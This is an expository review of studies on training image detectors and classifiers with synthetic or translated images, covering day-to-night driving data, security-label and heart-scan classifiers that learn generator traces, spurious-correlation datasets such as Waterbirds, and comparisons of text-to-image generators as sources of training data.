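Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, used this metric on BDD100K, a large collection of driving photographs. They translated labelled daytime photographs into night scenes and kept the original bounding boxes. They trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on the real day and translated night images together, and tested it on 3,929 real night photographs. For comparison, they also trained one detector on the 36,728 real day images alone and another on 27,971 real night images.

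The table gives results for some of the nine classes, with AP in percent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Training images | mAP | Car | Bus | Motorcycle | Traffic sign | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 13.75 | 25.21 | 18.93 | 6.88 | 18.55 | 8.28 |
| Day + CycleGAN | 13.16 | 26.08 | 17.36 | 5.70 | 19.29 | 4.60 |
| Day + CUT | 14.10 | 28.31 | 20.22 | 5.29 | 19.19 | 5.36 |
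| Day + UNSB | 14.27 | 28.35 | 22.83 | 6.02 | 14.88 | 5.93 |
| Day + MGUIT | 15.08 | 27.48 | 23.41 | 6.53 | 18.83 | 6.18 |
| Day + Li and colleagues' translator | 17.40 | 30.01 | 26.02 | 8.44 | 22.01 | 8.55 |
| Real night only | 17.86 | 32.59 | 26.50 | 8.43 | 23.83 | 11.93 |

UNSB, which changes day into night through a series of small steps, raised mAP from 13.75 to 14.27, but traffic-light AP fell from 8.28 to 5.93. Six of the nine classes gained a total of 11.58 points and the other three lost 6.88, so the average rose by about half a point. The 3.90-point gain on buses alone more than offset the loss on traffic lights. MGUIT, the best of the earlier translators by mAP, reached 15.08, with a traffic-light AP of 6.18.

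Li and colleagues tested ten earlier translators. Five raised mAP and five lowered it, but all ten reduced traffic-light AP, to between 3.45 and 6.49. Reporting AP for each class shows this loss, whereas someone choosing a translator by mAP could pick MGUIT and end up with a detector that was worse at traffic lights than one trained on no generated images.

### Invented lights in the background

Night photographs contain many small bright lights, such as signals, headlights and tail lights. Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary discriminator relies on these lights to recognise night-time style, which encourages the translator to add them. Their example images show tail lights and red and green signals in places where the day photograph had none.

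An invented signal is hallucinated structure, and it has no labelled box because all the boxes come from the day photograph. During training, a detector treats regions outside the boxes as background. If it marks the invented signal as a traffic light, the training loss penalises the mistake and lowers the detector's confidence. The detector may then become less confident about real traffic lights at night.

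MGUIT and two similar translators, DUNIT and InstaFormer, use the boxes to translate labelled objects more carefully. All three raised mAP to between 14.87 and 15.08, but traffic-light AP was still only 4.43 to 6.33. This fits the explanation, since none of them constrains what appears outside the boxes.

### Two losses that suppress invented objects

Li and colleagues added a second output to UNSB's discriminator, which labels each pixel as background or as one of the annotated classes. To train this output, they needed exact object outlines on real night photographs, but BDD100K's detection labels are only boxes. They used SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, to outline the object in each box. They enlarged the box by 10%, ran SAM2 again and kept the original outline only if the two outlines had an IoU above 0.9.

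The hallucination loss applies this pixel labeller to a translated image. Let $S_{\text{bg}}$ be the set of pixels that the annotations treat as background, and let $q_c(i)$ be the probability that pixel $i$ belongs to class $c$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{hl}} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{bg}}|}\sum_{i \in S_{\text{bg}}}\sum_{c=1}^{C} q_c(i)^2.$$

A background pixel with a traffic-light probability of 0.8 adds 0.64 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.01. The translator can lower this loss by making background regions look less like annotated objects.

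The suppression loss works on the translator's internal features, and only at pixels where some object class has a higher probability than background. Let $\hat{v}$ be the feature vector at such a pixel, $v^+$ the vector at the same place in the day photograph and $v_n^-$ the vectors at other places. Li and colleagues also keep a prototype $p_c$ for each class, which is a running average of the features of real night-time objects. With a constant $\tau$ that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences,

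$$L_{\text{supp}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat{v}\cdot v^+/\tau}}{e^{\hat{v}\cdot v^+/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\hat{v}\cdot v_n^-/\tau} + \sum_c e^{\hat{v}\cdot p_c/\tau}}.$$

The loss falls when the pixel's features become more like those of the original scene and less like those of a typical night-time traffic light, car or sign. An invented traffic light on a dark wall should therefore start to look more like the wall.

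### Evidence from removing the losses

Li and colleagues trained versions of their translator without one or both losses, then trained a detector on each version's output.

| Losses in use | mAP | Bus | Motorcycle | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.11 | 19.66 | 4.48 | 5.48 |
| Hallucination loss only | 15.55 | 22.15 | 8.42 | 7.01 |
| Suppression loss only | 16.43 | 25.49 | 7.97 | 7.45 |
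| Both | 17.40 | 26.02 | 8.44 | 8.55 |

The study's best causal evidence comes from comparing the four versions, which all used the same mixture of images. Traffic-light AP rose from 5.48 to 8.55 when both losses were added. This rise can't be explained by the smaller proportion of real day images in a mixed training set, which might by itself weaken the detector's recognition of traffic lights. AP exceeded the 8.28 of the detector trained on day images alone only when both losses were used.

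That last margin is only 0.27 points, and the paper gives no spread between repeated trainings. The abstract's gain of 31.7% for traffic lights matches a comparison with 6.49, the best result from an earlier translator (the body of the paper gives 30.7%). Most of the improvement therefore undoes damage that translation had caused. The detector trained on real night images reached 11.93, so the translated images closed little of the gap on this class.

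It is less certain that the losses work by removing invented lights. Li and colleagues show examples with fewer invented objects but do not report a count. The losses also raised bus AP by 6.36 points, twice the gain for traffic lights, so they may have improved the translations in other ways. For instance, the suppression loss directly rewards resemblance to the source photograph.

The researchers also did not inspect what the detector had learned. It may have learned a spurious feature, treating a coloured glow in a dark scene as a sign of background, and so missed real traffic lights. It may instead have marked street lamps and tail lights as traffic lights. Either error would lower AP, so we cannot tell from the published scores which one occurred.

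### Pedestrians at night

Pedestrian detection involves only one class, so gains on other classes cannot mask a loss. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) translated 4,266 labelled day photographs into night scenes. The photographs came from EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes from 12 European countries. They fine-tuned two day-trained detectors, Pedestron and YOLO, on the translated images and tested them on real night photographs. They measured the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine levels of false alarms, so lower is better.

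| Fine-tuning images | FID | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (day-trained detector) | – | 20% | 19% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 64.11 | 37% | 29% |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 38.36 | 21% | 21% |
| George and colleagues' translator | 22.57 | 16% | 18% |
| Real night photographs | – | 14% | 16% |

FID ranked the three translators correctly, but it did not predict that CycleGAN-Turbo's images would make both detectors worse. A distance computed from a detector's features was no more reliable. InstructPix2Pix's images harmed the detectors most, yet by this measure they were closer to real night photographs than the untranslated day photographs were.

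The comparison probably favours the researchers' own translator, since they ran the other two with default settings. InstructPix2Pix also shrank each photograph from 1920 × 1024 pixels to 576 × 320, which leaves little detail in a distant pedestrian. The researchers could test one safeguard within their own method more fairly. During training, a fixed detector checks each translated image, and the translator is penalised if pedestrians no longer appear where the labels place them. Without this penalty, YOLO's miss rate rose from 18% to 19.8%, slightly worse than with no translated images, while Pedestron's stayed at 16%.

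Adding real night photographs to the training data can hide the harm done by synthetic ones. When George and colleagues added about 850 real photographs to InstructPix2Pix's images, Pedestron's miss rate dropped from 37% to 19%, just below the 20% it had started with. They did not report results for a detector fine-tuned on the real photographs alone, which might have done better.

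## Security-label and heart-scan classifiers that learned the generator's traces

The driving studies did not establish which features their detectors had learned. Two studies of simpler classifiers come closer to doing so, because one class in their training sets was mostly real images and the other was mostly generated. This source-label correlation means that knowing whether an image is real helps to predict its label. In both studies, the classifiers appear to have sorted images by source.

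### A detector for peeled-off labels

Authentic Vision makes security labels to combat product counterfeiting, with a hologram that customers scan with a phone app. Peeling off a label exposes a diagonal grid, the VOID pattern, and the product no longer counts as genuine. The app uses a neural network to look for this pattern, which may cover only a small part of the label. If the company changes the shape of its labels, it has to collect and annotate new scans to retrain the network. In *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024) tested whether generated scans could replace real ones.

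The researchers had 289,309 real scans, each matched to a factory picture of the same label. They trained image translators to turn a factory picture into a realistic phone scan, one for genuine labels and another for labels showing the VOID pattern, which they call counterfeit. They used two methods, BicycleGAN (a GAN) and Palette (a diffusion model), and generated 50,000 scans per class with each.

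They then trained the detector five times on each combination of real and generated scans. The test set held 29,438 real scans of labels that neither the translators nor the detector had seen. Only 2,448 of these scans were counterfeit, so the target metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on genuine labels and the accuracy on counterfeits. A detector that classifies every label as counterfeit scores 50%.

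| Genuine training scans | Counterfeit training scans | Part of label used | Genuine correct | Counterfeit correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Centre | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | Centre | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | Whole | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Palette | Real | Centre | 42% | 96% | 76% (as printed) |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | Centre | 99% | 69% | 83% |
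| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | Whole | 99% | 63% | 81% |
| Palette | Palette | Centre | 88% | 73% | 81% |

The 76% balanced accuracy for Palette doesn't match the per-class accuracies, which average 69%. The spreads don't match either, since the balanced accuracy reportedly varied by 5 points between runs while the two accuracies it averages varied by 0 and 1. At least one printed number must be wrong, but the detector did worse than it did with two synthetic classes whether the true figure is 69% or 76%.

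### Why real counterfeits made the detector worse

Replacing the generated counterfeits in the training data with about 20,000 real ones reduced balanced accuracy with BicycleGAN from 83% to 56%. The detector misclassified almost every real genuine label as counterfeit.

In the mixed set, every genuine scan carries a generator trace and no counterfeit scan does. A detector can therefore classify the whole training set correctly by treating any label with a trace as genuine. Real scans from customers have no trace, so a detector using this rule would classify all of them as counterfeit. The rule also explains the 98% to 100% accuracy on counterfeits, which the detector could reach without looking for the VOID pattern.

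When both classes are synthetic, all the training scans carry traces, so the presence of a trace no longer distinguishes the classes. The detector could still learn the difference between the two translators' traces, but real scans have neither, so that difference doesn't make it assign them all to the same class. The detector must have learned something about the VOID pattern, since it recognised 99% of genuine labels and 69% of counterfeits.

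It still missed more counterfeits than the detector trained on real scans, and the generator's traces may not be the only reason. Some real counterfeits have the VOID pattern on only a small part of the label. BicycleGAN never produced labels like this, so a detector trained on its output had no examples of these harder cases.

FID was again a poor predictor of how well synthetic scans would train a detector. Palette had better (lower) FID scores than BicycleGAN, at 11.64 against 22.65 for genuine labels and 10.97 against 35.52 for counterfeits. But when both classes were synthetic, the detector trained on Palette's scans scored 81%, against 83% for BicycleGAN's, although Wimmer and colleagues had expected Palette's to do better. Palette's good FID score for counterfeits probably reflects memorisation, because its generated labels repeated the VOID pattern in the same position as in the training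 scans.

### Failed attempts to remove the traces

To make the traces visible, Wimmer and colleagues used the Fourier transform $F$, which describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves. They took $n = 5{,}000$ synthetic scans $S_i$ and as many real scans $R_i$ of one class and computed

$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log|F(S_i)| - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log|F(R_i)|.$$

If the generated scans had the same average mix of waves as the real ones, the result would be zero everywhere. BicycleGAN's output showed a distinct grid, probably from the way the network enlarges its internal image in steps. Palette's output showed other repeating patterns. The patterns also differed between the genuine and counterfeit translators, so a detector could tell the two synthetic classes apart without the VOID pattern.

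Wimmer and colleagues then tried two methods other researchers had developed to help generated images evade deepfake detectors. The mean-spectrum method subtracts the average difference between synthetic and real images from each synthetic image. The frequency-peaks method removes the spikes typical of generated images. Neither removed much of the pattern. When BicycleGAN generated both classes, balanced accuracy fell from 83% to 81% with the mean-spectrum method and to 57% with the frequency-peaks method. With Palette, it fell from 81% to 65% and 56%, respectively. The frequency-peaks method also altered colours and brightness, so it may have given the generated scans a new trace.

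The results for the mixed sets are hard to interpret. The paper concludes that neither method helped, yet it reports a rise from 56% to 62% for BicycleGAN with the mean-spectrum method. It also reports identical accuracies and spreads for BicycleGAN and Palette after each treatment, which looks like a copying error.

The evidence that the detector used the trace is indirect. Wimmer and colleagues inferred it because they could think of no other plausible reason for real data to make the detector worse. They did not test the detector on generated counterfeits, which it should have classified as genuine if it sorted by source.

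### Digits and heart scans in controlled mixtures

Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) ran that missing test in *Synthetic Simplicity*. They trained classifiers to separate two classes and used a parameter $\alpha$ to set how strongly an image's source, real or generated, predicted its class. Real images made up a share $\alpha$ of the first class and $1 - \alpha$ of the second, and the rest were generated. The rule "real images belong to the first class" is therefore right on a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set. At $\alpha = 1$ it is always right, at $\alpha = 0$ it is always wrong, so the reverse rule works perfectly, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is no better than guessing.

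The first task was to tell handwritten 2s from 4s, with 6,000 training images of each digit. The second was to tell two-chamber from four-chamber views in echocardiograms, which are ultrasound images of the heart. The two-chamber view shows the chambers on the left side. Babu and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on 400 images of each view. A diffusion model generated the synthetic echocardiograms from maps of where each heart structure should be.

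The test set contained equal numbers of real and synthetic images of both classes, with 100 of each kind for the heart scans. The results below are for $\alpha = 1$, when all the two-chamber training images were real and all the four-chamber ones were synthetic.

| Test images | Accuracy at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Real two-chamber | High |
| Synthetic four-chamber | High |
| Synthetic two-chamber | Near zero |
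| Real four-chamber | Near zero |

Near-zero accuracy is much stronger evidence than accuracy near 50%, which a network that had learned nothing useful would reach by chance. This network assigned almost every real four-chamber view to the wrong class. Only classification by image source would produce this pattern in all four groups. At $\alpha = 0$ the pattern reversed, and the digits showed a similar trend.

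Around $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy stayed steady in all four groups, so a weak correlation did little harm. Babu and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the sources within each class. They did not compare the balanced mixture with training on real images alone, so their results don't show that the synthetic images were worth adding.

Accuracy collapsed more abruptly for hearts than for digits as $\alpha$ moved towards either extreme. Babu and colleagues suggest that the heart views are harder to tell apart, which makes the network more likely to rely on the source. That fits the compression account of simplicity bias, but the heart classifier also had one-fifteenth as much training data and a different architecture, either of which could also explain the difference.

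### Old classes synthetic, new classes real

Some training methods create a source-label correlation by design. In class-incremental learning, a model learns new classes in stages and tends to forget the old ones. Developers can counter this by generating images of the old classes, but then only the newest classes have real images at any stage. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the model assigned real test photographs of old classes to the newest classes. Those were the only classes with real training images in the last stage.

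The paper treats the trace as a fixed shift in a network's internal features. If $z_{\text{real}}$ and $z_{\text{syn}}$ are the features of real and generated images of the same class, then on average

$$z_{\text{real}} - z_{\text{syn}} \approx -\mathcal{A}(\Theta),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the artefact and $\Theta$ stands for the generator's parameters. The class does not appear on the right-hand side, so one correction might serve all classes. This is an assumption about how a single, frozen generator behaves. It would not hold for Wimmer and colleagues' labels, where each class had its own translator and its own trace.

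The problem persists with better generators. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports a classifier that separated real from generated photographs with very high accuracy for the generators it examined. The comparison was within each class of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so the classifier could not rely on differences in what the pictures showed. In another experiment, a network trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones performed poorly on real images. A developer who validated it only on synthetic images would not have noticed.

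### Why balancing each class may not be enough

Developers sometimes add generated images to remove a spurious correlation in their real data. In Waterbirds, a dataset built to study this problem, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. A natural remedy is to generate waterbirds on land and landbirds on water until the groups are equal in size.

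Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) argue in *From Fake to Real* that balancing a dataset with generated images introduces a new shortcut. Suppose a developer has 100 real photos of each kind of bird, 95 against the usual background and 5 against an unusual one, and adds 90 generated images of each kind against the unusual background.

| Background | Real landbirds | Generated landbirds | Real waterbirds | Generated waterbirds |
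|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 95 | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Water | 5 | 90 | 95 | 0 |

Neither the background nor the source alone now predicts the class. Each kind of bird appears in 95 images on land and 95 on water. Each also has 100 real images and 90 generated ones, which satisfies Babu and colleagues' advice to balance the sources. But the background and source together still predict the class, because a real bird on water is usually a waterbird and a generated bird on water is always a landbird. A classifier that used this rule would be right on 370 of the 380 images, or 97%. On real photographs, it would judge by the background alone and misclassify every waterbird on land.

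Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic data can't remove this kind of correlation. Let $Y$ be the class, $B$ the background and $G$ the source. If $B$ predicts $Y$ in the real data, then for every dataset made by adding synthetic images,

$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y).$$

Adding synthetic images does not change the real ones, so among the real images the background predicts the class exactly as well as before. The theorem doesn't show that a network will use the combination, which requires it to recognise the source. It also doesn't cover methods that discard some real images or reweight them during training.

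### Pretraining on synthetic images, then fine-tuning on real ones

To remedy this, Qraitem and colleagues first train a network only on synthetic images, with equal numbers for every combination of class and background. They then fine-tune it on the real images. Each stage uses only one source, so the network can't use the source to predict the label.

They tested this on three datasets with correlations of up to 99.9%. One was SpuCo Animals, where the task is to recognise large dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds whose backgrounds mostly match their class. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst. The table gives results on real SpuCo Animals test images, averaged over the correlation strengths.

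| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% ± 5.4 | 68.1% |
| Balanced synthetic images only | 51.2% ± 0.3 | 77.0% |
| Real images plus a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% ± 5.8 | 76.8% |
| Real images, with synthetic ones filling the small groups | 59.5% ± 8.2 | 75.6% |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6% ± 5.4 | 82.8% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6% ± 2.3 | 83.4% |

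Training on synthetic images first, then real ones, raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points over the better of the two mixed sets. Separating the sources cannot explain the whole gain, because training on real images first also separates them and gave only 59.6%. Finishing on real images seems to matter as well, perhaps because it adapts the network to the kind of image used in the test.

The balance of the synthetic set also mattered. When the task was to recognise smiles in celebrity portraits and the spurious feature was gender, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images. Pretraining on synthetic portraits with the same imbalance as the real ones raised it to 69.6%, and pretraining on balanced ones raised it to 82.3%.

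Fine-tuning on biased real data can bring the original shortcut back. Qraitem and colleagues therefore combined their method with corrections such as GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups where the model does badly. This added about 3 points on average. The same kind of correction helped the mixed training sets much more. For real images plus a balanced synthetic set, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0%, nearly the 70.3% that two-stage training reached without any correction. A developer who knows the source and background of every image can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by reweighting.

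There is less direct evidence about which features the networks learned. Heat maps of a few images suggest that networks trained on mixed data used generator errors, such as a dog's paw with three toes instead of four. The network trained on real images plus a balanced synthetic set had a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on synthetic test images but only 48.9% on real ones, which would be expected if it used different features for each source. But the gap was 9.2 points for the network trained on the other mixed set, smaller than the 16.6 points for two-stage training.

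### When the generator ignores the prompt

Balanced pretraining works only if the generated images match their prompts. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* that Stable Diffusion often draws a waterbird on water when prompted for a "waterbird on land". A dataset with balanced prompts therefore still links waterbirds to water.

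They fine-tuned the generator on images from each group of the real dataset to make it imitate them more closely. In their most elaborate version, they divided each group into clusters of similar images and fine-tuned a separate generator on each cluster. They then scored the generated images with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and kept the best 75%. After training a classifier on these images, they retrained only its last layer on real data, to limit how much of the original bias it could relearn.

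The table shows worst-group accuracy on real test images, first with each dataset's original bias and then with 99.9% of the training images following the spurious correlation. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. In UTKFace the task is to recognise gender and the spurious feature is age.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 63.7% / 29.0% | 47.8% / 31.7% | 74.3% / 31.0% |
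| GroupDRO, real images only | 91.4% / 23.5% | 88.9% / 27.2% | 81.6% / 30.5% |
| Qraitem and colleagues' two stages | 69.5% / 57.3% | 68.9% / 22.8% | 67.4% / 55.0% |
| Unmodified generator, last layer retrained | 74.6% / 69.9% | 76.4% / 77.1% | 62.0% / 67.8% |
| Clustered generators, last layer retrained | 88.1% / 84.2% | 84.1% / 81.8% | 76.0% / 60.5% |

With the original bias, GroupDRO, which used no synthetic images, beat every method that did on all three datasets. The generated images helped when the bias was extreme and the real data contained almost no exceptions to it. In that setting, the clustered generators reached 84.2% on Waterbirds, while GroupDRO fell to 23.5%.

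In this comparison, Qraitem and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary training on real images in two cases: UTKFace with its original bias and CelebA with extreme bias. Basu and colleagues ran it with the published code, but they argue that it needs extensive tuning because it fine-tunes the whole network. Their own clustered generators also did worse than the unmodified one on UTKFace with extreme bias, and many of the generated images for the rare groups were irrelevant or unlike the real photographs.

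Fine-tuning a separate generator for each group may also give each group its own trace, as happened with the security labels. Basu and colleagues did not test for this. The classifier's high scores on real Waterbirds images suggest that it did not learn mainly from any such traces in that dataset.

### Penalising reliance on edited pixels

Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use a record of where each part of an image came from. Their method applies when a generator edits a real photograph, for instance by replacing the background behind a bird. They build a mask $M$ by comparing the photograph before and after editing. The mask is 1 where the pixels stayed similar, which should be the bird, and 0 where they changed a lot.

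During training, they compute how much the score $f_y$ for the correct class would respond to a small change in each pixel of the edited image $\tilde{x}$. They penalise any response in the edited region:

$$L_{\text{PG}} = \left\lVert (1 - M) \odot \nabla_{\tilde{x}} f_y(\tilde{x}) \right\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the gradient pixel by pixel. The total loss is the usual classification loss plus a small multiple of this penalty. A classifier that relies on the new background pays for it, even if its prediction is correct.

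On Waterbirds, accuracy was 62.2% without edited images and 71.4% with them. The penalty raised it to 80.7%, averaged over several runs with a spread of 1.6 points. (The paper's text gives the last gain as 9.6 points, but its table shows 9.3.) Accuracy rose much less on two other datasets, from 71.7% to 72.0% on one covering 200 bird species and from 83.5% to 84.4% on one of wild animals photographed by automatic cameras.

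The location of the penalty matters. In a related task, the network had to find birds in images that combined rectangular pieces of two photographs, so the origin of every pixel was known. It scored 62.3% without the penalty, 65.1% with the correct mask, 60.5% with a random mask, and 61.1% with a penalty over the whole image.

The masks are less reliable for images edited by a generator, and Nagano and colleagues acknowledge that many of these masks include leftover background or synthetic artefacts. Enlarging or shrinking the unchanged region by 30% lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the method tolerates moderate errors.

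On Waterbirds, the penalty reduced reliance on backgrounds. Nagano and colleagues did not test it on a dataset where an image's source predicts its class, and it seems poorly suited to the traces in the security labels. A generator produced those scans in full, so they contain no untouched region to protect. Even in an edited photograph, a faint trace could extend across the bird, where the mask would still let the classifier use it.

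## Everyday photographs: classifiers trained on text-to-image output

The security-label and heart-scan classifiers could predict an image's label from its source. That shortcut disappears if all the training images are generated, but a classifier trained this way still tends to do worse on real photographs than one trained on them.

One possible cause is artefacts such as blur and unnatural texture, which can spoil the details a classifier needs or lead it to learn details that real photographs lack. The other is wrong content, such as an aircraft with too many engines or hundreds of dogs in the same pose. It matters which does more harm, because better prompts might correct the content but would not remove the blur.

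### The retrieval baseline

Some of the best results for generated images came from a comparison that favoured them. A method called SynCLR used Stable Diffusion to generate images suited to particular recognition tasks. A model trained on those images could outperform one trained on LAION-2B, the general collection of two billion captioned web images that Stable Diffusion had learned from. This is surprising because a generator's output can't contain more information about its training data than the data themselves do.

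Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that such comparisons confuse whether the images are synthetic with whether someone chose them for the task. They proposed a retrieval baseline, which involves searching the generator's training data for real images of the same classes and training on those instead.

For the synthetic set, a language model wrote captions for each class name and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from them. For the real set, the researchers took LAION-2B images whose captions contained the class name or whose content was close to it according to CLIP. They scored every image in both sets against its label with CLIP and kept the top 30% per class. They also removed LAION images that resembled the test photographs.

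They fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on one set or the other and tested it on real photographs from five benchmarks, covering ImageNet's broad categories, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. They measured zero-shot accuracy, which is the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy without further training, and linear-probe accuracy. For the linear probe, they froze the encoder and trained a new final layer on the benchmark's real training images, which tests whether the encoder's features are useful for the task.

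Generated images helped most on aircraft, where the task is to name the model of the plane:

| Fine-tuning images | Linear-probe accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Generated images can improve accuracy, but 15,000 retrieved photographs helped about as much as 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. On textures, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, and larger generated sets did worse. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, generated images could lower zero-shot accuracy, while retrieved images did not lower it on any benchmark.

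Retrieval might have an unfair advantage if LAION-2B contains the benchmarks' training photographs. To check this, Geng and colleagues removed close matches, on average 1.9% of the retrieved images, and accuracy hardly changed. Using two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and two other ways of writing prompts did not close the gap either. But retrieval requires access to the generator's training data, which many developers keep private.

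Zero-shot accuracy offers a clue to the cause. The encoder trained on 500,000 generated aircraft images had similar linear-probe accuracy to the one trained on 15,000 retrieved images, but its zero-shot accuracy was 28.9%, compared with 39.5%. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear, but the generated ones often had other arrangements. Geng and colleagues suggest that these images taught the encoder what aircraft look like in general, but not which details belong to which aircraft model. The linear probe then learned those details from real photographs.

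Filtering did not catch these errors. CLIP gave the generated images higher scores on average than the retrieved ones. Three generated "flutes" that were obviously wrong scored between 0.263 and 0.285, above the 0.249 that was enough to place a retrieved flute in the top 30%.

### Adding artefacts to real photographs

To separate artefacts from content, Geng and colleagues passed the retrieved photographs through Stable Diffusion. They added noise of strength $\gamma$ to a photograph $x_0$ and had the generator remove it, prompted only with the class name:

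$$x^{(\gamma)} = \text{denoise}\big(\text{add noise}(x_0, \gamma),\ \gamma\big).$$

They repeated this at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1. At low strengths the result shows the same aircraft with the same engines, but Stable Diffusion has redrawn the fine detail.

If lightly processed copies make worse training data than the original photographs, the artefacts are the cause, because the content is the same. Processed photographs and fully generated pictures both contain Stable Diffusion's artefacts, so a difference in how well they work as training data suggests that content is the cause.

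On aircraft, processing at any strength lowered accuracy, so artefacts cause some of the harm. On ImageNet, accuracy held up until a strength of about 0.5, perhaps because telling a cat from a bus takes less fine detail than telling two airliners apart. Content matters too, since aircraft photographs processed at 0.5 still made much better training data than fully generated pictures. From 0.6 upwards, the processing damaged engines and wheels, so comparing processed photographs with the originals no longer isolates the effect of artefacts. Even then, the processed photographs were better training data than the generated pictures, which Geng and colleagues tentatively attribute to the photographs' more natural composition.

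The second comparison is weaker because it depends on a photograph processed at 0.5 having artefacts as severe as those of a fully generated picture, which Geng and colleagues did not measure. If the processed photograph's artefacts are milder, some of the difference they attribute to content is due to artefacts. They also plotted these results without giving percentages, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributes.

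*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) reports numbers for a simpler test. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of an image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The researchers compressed and decoded real photographs without generating anything, trained a standard network (ResNet-50) on the results and tested it on untouched photographs. They repeated this with images filtered to keep only coarse or only fine detail.

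| Training photographs | Whole image | Coarse detail only | Fine detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compression | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Through SDXL's compression | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Through Flux's compression | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Compression alone badly damages fine detail, but a network given the whole image mostly does not need that detail. The same network reached only 45.5% accuracy when trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from scratch. Compression therefore accounts for 2.5 points of a 27.5-point accuracy gap. The remaining 25 points include the effects of any artefacts from the denoising steps and of all the errors in content.

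### Newer generators, worse training data

If synthetic images harm classifiers mainly because their content is wrong, generators that follow prompts more closely should make better training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested this with thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025. They used each generator to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with the class name alone as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each generator's images and tested it on real ImageNet photographs and on new images from the same generator.

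| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-Dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
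| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The best training data came from the oldest generator and the worst from one of the newest. The decline is less steady than the paper's wording suggests, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than the models from 2023. Some of the lowest scores came from "turbo" models, which sacrifice quality for speed. Still, generators that scored higher on prompt-following tended to produce worse training data. Object detectors showed a similar pattern, with an average precision of 20.2 when trained on real photographs, 11.9 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 on images from Qwen-Image.

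A developer who tested only on generated images would choose SDXL-Turbo. The classifier trained on its images correctly labelled 99.2% of generated images but only 10.3% of real photographs.

The likely reason is a lack of variety. A classifier trained on real photographs recognised the generated images fairly easily, so most of them showed the right object. But newer models tended to centre that object against a plain or blurred background. The researchers measured variety by coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close by in a network's feature space. Sets with higher coverage generally produced more accurate classifiers.

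The researchers then replaced the class names with detailed captions that a language model wrote from the real training photographs. Coverage and accuracy both rose, most for the generators that had done worst. This is a best case, because a developer who already has the photographs has less need for a generator. The captions may also have cleared up ambiguity, since the class name "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.

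The researchers trained one kind of network on patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which contain texture but almost no shape, and another on depth maps, which contain shape but no texture. The gap between generated and real training data was much wider for the patches, and better captions barely narrowed it. Narrow content therefore seems to be the main problem with short prompts, but poor texture remains when the prompts improve.

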